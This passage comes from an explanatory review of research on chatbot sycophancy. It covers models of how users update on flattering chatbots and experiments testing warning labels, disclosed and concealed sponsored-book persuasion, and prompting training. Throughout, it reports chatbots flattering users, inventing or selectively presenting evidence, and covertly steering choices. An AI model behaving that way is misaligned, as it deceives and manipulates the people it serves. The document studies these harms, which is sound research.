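| Chatbot may invent evidence | False certainty rises with flattery, to 50% of conversations | More false certainty than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies flatter |
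| Chatbot only selects true evidence | Less than with invention, but more than with an impartial chatbot even when 10% of replies flatter | More than with an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of replies flatter |

The informed user is much safer. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the charts for informed users go up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.

### Why informed users do better, and why some are still misled

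The informed user sometimes voices one view and sometimes the opposite. If the chatbot supports both, she infers that it is flattering her, so she gives its agreement less weight. The startup founder who gave ChatGPT weak business ideas ran a similar test on purpose.

This protection weakens if early replies push her towards the false view, because she will then rarely state the true one. Suppose she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. If she were right, an impartial chatbot would support her 60% of the time. If she is wrong, a chatbot that flatters in a third of its replies and may invent evidence will also support her 60% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 40%). She can't tell the two cases apart, however long she repeats the claim. She could tell them apart by saying that vaccines are safe, because the impartial chatbot would then support her 40% of the time and the flattering one 73%.

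False certainty becomes less common once a chatbot that invents evidence flatters in 60% or more of its replies, because heavy flattery is easier to detect. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that only selected true evidence misled informed users more often than one that invented evidence. They suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

Even perfect reasoning can't eliminate false certainty. Evidence that favors a claim by 99 to 1 turns up 99 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, so it can turn up in at most 1 in 99 conversations when the claim is false. For the informed user, this limit holds on average over all the flattery rates she thought possible, so she can be falsely certain somewhat more often at particular rates. The paper's title is most alarming as a description of the naive user, who reasons perfectly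 from a false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk matters for a product with a billion users.

Even a user with a correct theory of the chatbot may not learn the truth from it. When she finds that it flatters most of the time, she discounts nearly everything it reports, so she avoids a false belief but her confidence stays close to 50%.

A user who knows that a chatbot flatters her should still pay attention when it objects. If the chatbot always flatters but can't invent evidence, it objects only when both pieces of evidence contradict her view. Its objection changes the odds by a factor of 2.25, compared with 1.5 for an impartial chatbot's. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) similarly argues that, in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a proposal in a way that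 a neutral adviser's can't.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a user who is looking for a general rule. She tells the chatbot her current guess, and it replies with an example chosen to fit that guess. She treats the example as if it were drawn at random from the world.

Suppose many users have seen the same evidence, which makes rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely. About 60% of them propose A and receive examples typical of A, while the others propose B and receive examples typical of B. Batista and Griffiths prove that the group's average belief in A stays at 60%, however many examples the users receive. But each user becomes more confident, until about 60% are certain of A and 40% are certain of B, whichever rule is true. This happens even if no user is biased towards their own opinion.

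A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would realize that it would have sent the same ones whichever rule was true. She should ignore them and stay at 60%. To learn more about which rule is true, she needs examples that don't depend on her guess, which she might get by keeping the guess to herself.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with 557 people, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence for the next round. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

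| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. Of the participants who used a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to have been what kept people from finding it.

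Random sequences helped most. About 70% of participants who saw them still failed, but the large drop in confidence suggests that most of these participants realized their guess was wrong. Sequences chosen to contradict a guess may have helped less because they often left a similar guess standing. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "numbers that go up by two" but not "numbers that go up in equal steps". The comparison of confidence is less certain because 16.1% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

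The results support the model's account of the naive user, but they don't show whether knowing about the bias would have helped, because participants received no warning about how the chatbot chose its sequences. The puzzle was also abstract, and participants had no stake in the answer.

### Advice from an interested party

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed adviser whose interests differ from the listener's. They found that the adviser reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies.

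Suppose hotels score anywhere from 0 to 100 for quality, with every score equally likely, and a travel agent wants customers to think each hotel is 10 points better than it is. The agent can't credibly report exact scores. If customers believed them, the agent would add 10 points. If customers learned to subtract 10, the agent would add 20, and so on. But customers can believe a vaguer report of "poor" for scores below 30 or "good" for scores above 30. Customers who hear "poor" estimate 15, and those who hear "good" estimate 65. For a hotel that scores exactly 30, the agent would like customers to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates. The agent therefore prefers to say "poor" below 30 and "good" above 30, so neither report is a lie. If the agent wanted to add 25 points or more, customers couldn't rely on even these two reports and would learn nothing.

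In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can tell the listener nothing useful. When their interests partly align, listeners who understand the adviser's incentive aren't fooled on average, but they can't recover the detail lost because of that incentive.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can lie freely, like the chatbot that invents evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with others in which advisers can withhold information but not lie, like the chatbot that selects true evidence.

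A chatbot differs from the travel agent because its habits come largely from training, and it doesn't raise its scores as soon as one customer starts to discount them. A user can therefore subtract a steady slant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* models this case. Suppose two people guess that a used bicycle is worth $60 and $40, and the chatbot's evidence suggests $50. It shifts its answer $5 towards each person's guess, telling them $55 and $45. If both know about the slant, they correct the advice to $50. If they also give the advice and their own guess equal weight, they end up at $55 and $45, and the gap between them shrinks from $20 to $10. Naive users would take the advice at face value and end up $15 apart. If the chatbot shifted its answers by $15 and neither person expected it, the gap would grow to $25. An unpredictable slant makes even informed users less accurate, because they can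 subtract only its average.

In the accompanying experiment, 1,510 Americans faced decisions such as how much to invest or give away. They said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot, although sycophantic, brought people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. One told to be more sycophantic made no clear difference compared with no chatbot. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

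People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did. This fits the idea that users learn from experience to correct for flattery, but frequent users may also differ in other ways. The conversations lasted at most four minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out the slow drift that Chandra and colleagues simulated over 100 rounds.

Companies may also adapt to how their users check answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that earns nothing from agreement but wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. Suppose a user expects a figure of 50 and the chatbot's evidence points to 90. A reliable chatbot should answer close to its evidence, perhaps 86, while a less reliable one should stay nearer the user's expectation and answer 70. To make the less reliable chatbot look reliable,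 the company would have it exaggerate by answering above 70, even if users checked every answer. But if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by pulling some answers towards what users already believe.

A user who heeds objections should therefore not check only objections. In the example of the adviser whose replies are half automatic, a check is also more useful after agreement than after an objection, because agreement leaves the woman only 60% sure that she is right, while an objection leaves her 80% sure that she is wrong.

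### Assumptions about the user

These models assume that an informed user knows things that are hard to learn. Chandra and colleagues assume that the chatbot flatters at the same rate throughout a conversation and that the user knows how reliable its impartial replies are. Real chatbots flatter more on some topics than on others. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 study by Çelebi and colleagues, in which language models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. A user who learned the flattery rate from questions about arithmetic would trust the chatbot's agreement about law too much.

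Even researchers have trouble measuring how often chatbots agree with users regardless of the evidence. Chandra and colleagues put the rate at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in the same study changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the 50% to 70% estimate may be too high.

The informed user also has to update correctly. In the simulations, every round brings new evidence, but a real chatbot may repeat one argument in different words. A user who counts each version as new evidence will become too confident, even if she properly discounts each one for the chatbot's incentives.

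Finally, the ideal user does not want to be flattered. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions still deepened. The simulated user gives agreement less weight as soon as she suspects flattery, but a person who enjoys the praise or has made plans based on it may not.

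## Experiments that warn users about flattery

The informed user in the mathematical models knows from the start that a chatbot may flatter her. Real users could learn this from a warning, and some US state legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots, especially to protect minors. How much a warning adds depends on what people already notice.

### What users notice without a warning

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student used a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected those ideas for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions. They differed only in that one was instructed to be sycophantic.

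Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and followed the advice of both about equally often, so they didn't adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice. They spent about 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot over-relying on it, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

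Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none, and five mentioned only things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The other seven described something close to sycophancy. On average, students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable.

Many students thought their own prompts had caused the differences. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Similarly, Facebook users who didn't know that the News Feed filtered posts blamed themselves when they missed a friend's post.

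Knowing about sycophancy in general doesn't seem to have helped students notice it much. Twelve students told the interviewers about real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Four of them noticed sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve students. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that warnings may not help much either, because they give people the same kind of general knowledge.

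Flattery may be easier to recognize in someone else's conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate their agreement with statements such as that the chatbot "showed excessive flattery". Readers gave higher sycophancy scores to chatbots told to flatter the user than to chatbots told to challenge the user. The readers had no stake in the conversation, and the statements drew their attention to flattery.

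The readers' opinions varied with the kind of sycophancy they perceived. They tended to think badly of chatbots that seemed obsequious but well of those that seemed excited to talk, and uncritical agreement had mixed associations.

Users notice when a chatbot challenges them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with three versions told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%.

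Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its disagreement.

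These ratings were a poor guide to how much each version influenced people. Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used. Policy questions have no agreed answer and the email task was fairly easy, so neither study could show whether people accept more wrong answers from a sycophantic chatbot.

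### Less trust, same influence

When people ask for advice about a quarrel, the chatbot usually hears only one side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either defended or condemned their behavior.

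After these live chats, participants whose chatbot had defended them felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on feeling in the right and willingness to make amends were larger for the imagined conflicts.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts tested whether people are less influenced by a source they trust less. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although all the replies came from AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, rating its moral integrity, for instance, about 1.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 7. But the label didn't significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. *Slapping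 an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't affect how persuasive the messages were.

Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. A warning might therefore work by making the chatbot seem less objective. But the causation could also be reversed, with people calling a reply objective because it tells them they were right. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the non-sycophantic one.

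The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever had happened. Some of the one-point difference may therefore come from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a fairer comparison, a chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. However, the result in its title is about how people experience talking to other people, not whether they feel in the right.

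### The warning-label experiment

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the chat window, three of which showed a banner above the conversation throughout:

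- **No banner.**
- **AI banner:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy banner:** This identified the chatbot as AI and continued, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact banner:** This repeated the sycophancy banner and added that such behavior "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the quarrel, and how willing they were to make amends. The table compares each banner with no banner using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If d is 0.15, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 54% of the time. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what effects are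 compatible with the data.

| Outcome | AI banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its capability | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
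| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The sycophancy and impact banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. No banner significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

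### How much the result rules out

The researchers decided in advance that the smallest benefit worth caring about was d = 0.15. They would count the data as evidence that a banner didn't work only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. By this rule, only two of the six results for influence are clear evidence that a banner had no meaningful effect, namely the effects of the AI banner and the impact banner on willingness to make amends.

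The AI banner's effect on participants' feeling of being in the right is borderline. The other three intervals include benefits of up to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore shows that any benefit from the sycophancy banner was probably small, but not that the banner failed on either measure. The abstract accurately says that the explicit labels do "not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence, but the paper's title is a little too strong.

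The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it looks. The impact banner reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.09 on feeling in the right only a little over a third of the time. The gap is clearer for willingness to make amends, where the banner's estimated effect is almost zero.

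Still, the confidence intervals in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues imply a gap of roughly d = 0.6 between their defending and condemning chatbots in how much participants felt in the right. The impact banner's estimated effect is about a seventh of that gap, and even the top of its confidence interval is only about a third, so most of the gap would remain. For willingness to make amends, the gap was only about 0.26, and the sycophancy banner might have closed as much as two-thirds of it or widened it slightly.

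All four groups talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the banners make people less sure of themselves only when the chatbot is sycophantic. To test that, the researchers would also need to put the banners above an impartial chatbot.

Nobody knew who was right in the participants' quarrels. Someone who had behaved well made no mistake by accepting the chatbot's support, and a warning banner that shook their confidence would have done harm. Warnings could also put people off useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but still improved people's average accuracy on questions that had a right answer.

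The banners told people what the chatbot does but not why. They didn't mention raters who prefer agreement or a company that wants users to come back, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an incentive-based theory. Explaining why the chatbot flatters might make a warning more convincing or help people guess where flattery is likely. It might also only lower their trust a little further.

### Why flattery might survive a warning

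Participants felt about equally understood, validated and cared for whether or not they saw a warning banner. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through their feelings, while banners affect only their considered opinions of the chatbot.

Older research on advertising supports this idea. In *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied compliments from companies that plainly wanted to sell something. People consciously discounted the compliments, but their favorable first reaction persisted alongside the more skeptical judgment and had more influence on their later behavior. This is discouraging for incentive-based theories, because the flattery worked even though people could see the motive. But the study was about attitudes to a company, and people may find it easier to reconsider a quarrel, where they can think through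 what each side did.

Feelings are probably only part of the explanation. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral ones and found that tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt. They also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A warning banner can't supply that point of view. Someone who has argued with her sister may believe the warning and still not know how the argument looked to her sister.

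In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in political discussions. According to PsyPost, they compared the effects of one-sided facts and validation, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same is true of quarrels, a chatbot that presented the missing side would help more than a banner.

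Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may think a warning applies to others and not to them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. This would fit the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* who had seen sycophancy elsewhere but missed it in their own session. The banner's wording may have made this easier. It said that the chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong", and people who are sure they are right may decide that the warning doesn't apply to them. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants whether the chatbot had flattered them personally, but they report no such question.

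Research on misinformation faces a related problem. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, studied training people to recognize manipulative techniques, such as emotional language. They note that trained people are better at recognizing a technique when a researcher asks about it, but that it isn't clear whether they also spot it unprompted. The banner at least stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember it, but they still had to decide which of the chatbot's sentences it applied to.

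Ibrahim and colleagues' third suggestion is that a warning makes people feel they understand the chatbot, and so more willing to rely on it. The data give this little support. Five of the six estimates for influence are slightly in the helpful direction, and the more explicit banners made participants less willing to use the chatbot again. A warning could still give some people false confidence while helping others, which would make the average effect smaller.

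A simpler possibility is that the banners were too weak. They reduced perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if people's judgment of the quarrel depended heavily on how objective they thought the chatbot was, such a small change would have affected that judgment too little for this experiment to detect.

### Warnings about politics and training in prompting

Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, studied warnings in political discussions. Inoculation here means warning people about a misleading kind of message before they see it, often with an example and a rebuttal. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused. This makes it less likely that the weak results for quarrels are limited to personal conflicts.

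A warning may still affect where people go for advice. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculation discouraged people from using unreliable news sources but didn't neutralize the misinformation. The sycophancy and impact banners likewise made people less willing to return to the chatbot. If people acted on that reluctance, they would have fewer flattering conversations. But they might switch to another chatbot that flatters them as much, or avoid the chatbot for questions it answers well.

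A warning that mentioned motives had a clearer effect on how much a chatbot influenced people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that chatbots "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

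The warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI. The banner experiment found roughly the opposite, with lower trust but no clear drop in influence. However, Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in one particular chatbot, while Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general.

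The two situations differed in more than whether the warning mentioned motives. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against participants' views unless they had started near the middle of the scale, so most people could resist it by keeping the opinion they already had. To resist a flattering chatbot, a person has to question a belief they would like to keep. An experiment that gave both kinds of warning in both situations could separate the effect of mentioning motives from the effect of the situation.

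Orchinik and Rand's results don't show that the warning made people more discerning either, because every participant talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The warning might have made people equally resistant to a chatbot that was correcting a real mistake. Orchinik and Rand recognize this and call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more skeptical in general.

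Users can also try to get less sycophantic answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank options in survival puzzles. Participants ranked the options alone, discussed the problem with an AI assistant, and then made a final ranking. They did this before and after training in prompt writing that was either general or focused on sycophancy.

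When participants' mistakes carried over into the assistant's answers, both its advice and their final rankings were worse. After the training, the assistant copied incorrect rankings less directly and gave better advice, but some errors still carried over. Users can prevent this by not sharing their ranking. Someone asking about a quarrel could similarly describe it without saying which person they are, though their account might still be one-sided.

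## Experiments that reveal commercial or hidden aims

After a general warning about motives, users still have to work out what a particular chatbot is designed to promote. Other experiments name the aim, such as selling certain books or steering people towards risky investments. Research on human advisers suggests that naming the aim could help people or backfire.

### Why naming an aim might help or backfire

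In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. For example, a couple may hurry if they believe an estate agent who says another buyer is about to make an offer. But if they know that agents earn a commission and often hint at rival buyers, they may treat the claim as a sales tactic and ask for proof. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) explain in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that people can then reinterpret the message as a strategic act instead of neutral advice.

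Persuasion knowledge is much like a folk theory, so the model gives some reason to hope that incentive-based theories protect people. But the couple still have to recognize the tactic when the agent uses it, and they need another way to judge what the house is worth.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make matters worse. In the experiment, described in Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students acted as advisers or guessers. Advisers examined jars of coins closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. For some guessers, a note in large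 bold type under the suggestion disclosed the adviser's incentive.

| What earned the adviser more | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion | Average excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted high guesses exaggerated more than twice as much when the guesser knew about their incentive. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects the guesser to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, as the travel agent in Crawford and Sobel's model would. They call this strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein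 and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms further.

The average suggestion was $4 higher with disclosure, so guessers had to discount it by an extra $4 just to offset the increase. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the bias, so disclosure can leave them worse off.

People may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have read it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others that this person wanted them to answer too low. Others read that the number was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them in either direction. Answers shifted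 strongly toward the suggestions, with no detectable difference between the notices.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), people who learn of an adviser's conflict may follow advice they distrust because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can refuse in private, so it is probably weaker with a chatbot than with a doctor.

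Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing may not carry over to chatbots either. A chatbot could push harder in response to a label only if it had information about the label, for example in its system prompt.

### Describing motives or values beforehand

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports an early direct test of how people respond to being told about a chatbot's motives. Each of the 310 participants read that a chatbot for mental health support either cared about them, had no motives, or had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. They then talked to it for about 30 minutes and rated it. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Neither chatbot changed with the description.

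MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who read the caring description of the chatbot believed it, as did 79% of those who read the neutral one, but only 44% of those who read the malicious one. People who read the caring description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher.

The participants who rejected the malicious description were right, since nobody had built the chatbot to deceive them. They may have trusted their own experience of it over what the researchers had said. But people who judge a chatbot this way could also dismiss a true warning about a manipulative one that seems kind.

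The descriptions also affected the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. The malicious description had the opposite effect, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. A person who expects hostility may therefore prompt replies that support that expectation, much as a Facebook user who likes only certain friends' posts will see more posts from those friends.

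The study shows that a belief about a chatbot's motives can change people's opinions of it even when the chatbot is no different. Because the study measured opinions, it doesn't show whether such a belief improves anyone's decisions.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) studied how people used an AI's writing suggestions after learning about its values. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favorite festival or a request for two weeks' leave. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested how to continue, and they could press a key to accept a suggestion. Before they began, some participants saw a chart of the AI's values, which showed how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, on matters such as the importance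 of family and religion.

The AI's suggestions made up 36% of the text by writers who saw no chart and 24% of the text by writers who saw one before doing anything else. Two other groups answered the values questions themselves before seeing a chart, and one of these groups saw a chart that compared their answers with the AI's. Neither of these groups used significantly less AI text than the writers who saw no chart. The statistical test appears to have treated each writer's two texts as independent, which would make the drop from 36% to 24% look more certain than it is.

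Gao and colleagues checked the suggestions and found that most were neutral towards the values in the chart. A writer who wanted to keep the AI's view of religion out of her text had little reason to reject a neutral phrase about festival food. The drop therefore looks more like a general reluctance to use the AI than better judgment about which suggestions to reject. Among writers who saw a chart, those whose social values differed more from the AI's also used less of its text. They may have rejected suggestions that didn't suit them, or felt less at ease with a system whose values differed from their own.

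Using fewer suggestions may still have been worthwhile. Texts by writers who saw the chart first were less alike, and more often contained personal stories, than texts by writers who saw no chart.

### Labels on sponsored books

Advertising has already come to ChatGPT, and many models will favor a sponsor if a company asks them to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice and resist a chatbot's sales pitch. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books that each person saw "sponsored", and promoted them in one of five ways:

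- Search: an ordinary search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page.
- Placement: a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Disclosed persuasion: the chatbot had the same aim, but participants first read a warning that it would promote some books, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
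- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results didn't differ significantly between models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had favored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

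| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made little difference to how often people picked one, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them raised the rate by 34 percentage points.

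The warning and labels lowered it by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. Disclosure might therefore have removed almost half of persuasion's effect or none of it, and the best estimate is about a sixth. The comparison is also slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment, because Salvi and colleagues tested the undisclosed version in January 2026 and the disclosed one in February.

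People who noticed bias usually located it correctly. In the undisclosed persuasion group, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, and in the disclosed group 87% were. But most people noticed no bias, and even with a warning and labels on the screen, 60% reported none. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that openly labeled promotion doesn't count as bias, in which case they understood more than their answers suggest.

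The chatbots' methods may also explain why the labels had little effect. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly and briefly. How much a chatbot played down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own methods in each conversation. But if playing down the alternatives does work, a "Sponsored" label addresses the wrong tactic. It may lead a reader to discount the praise for a sponsored thriller, but it won't restore her interest in a rival that the chatbot described as slow.

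Unlike Cain's human advisers, the chatbots didn't push harder after disclosure. They used almost the same methods with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Chatbots told to conceal their aim promoted sponsored books less strongly, so a seller who used them would lose some sales but be less likely to be caught.

### What people did when they learned the truth

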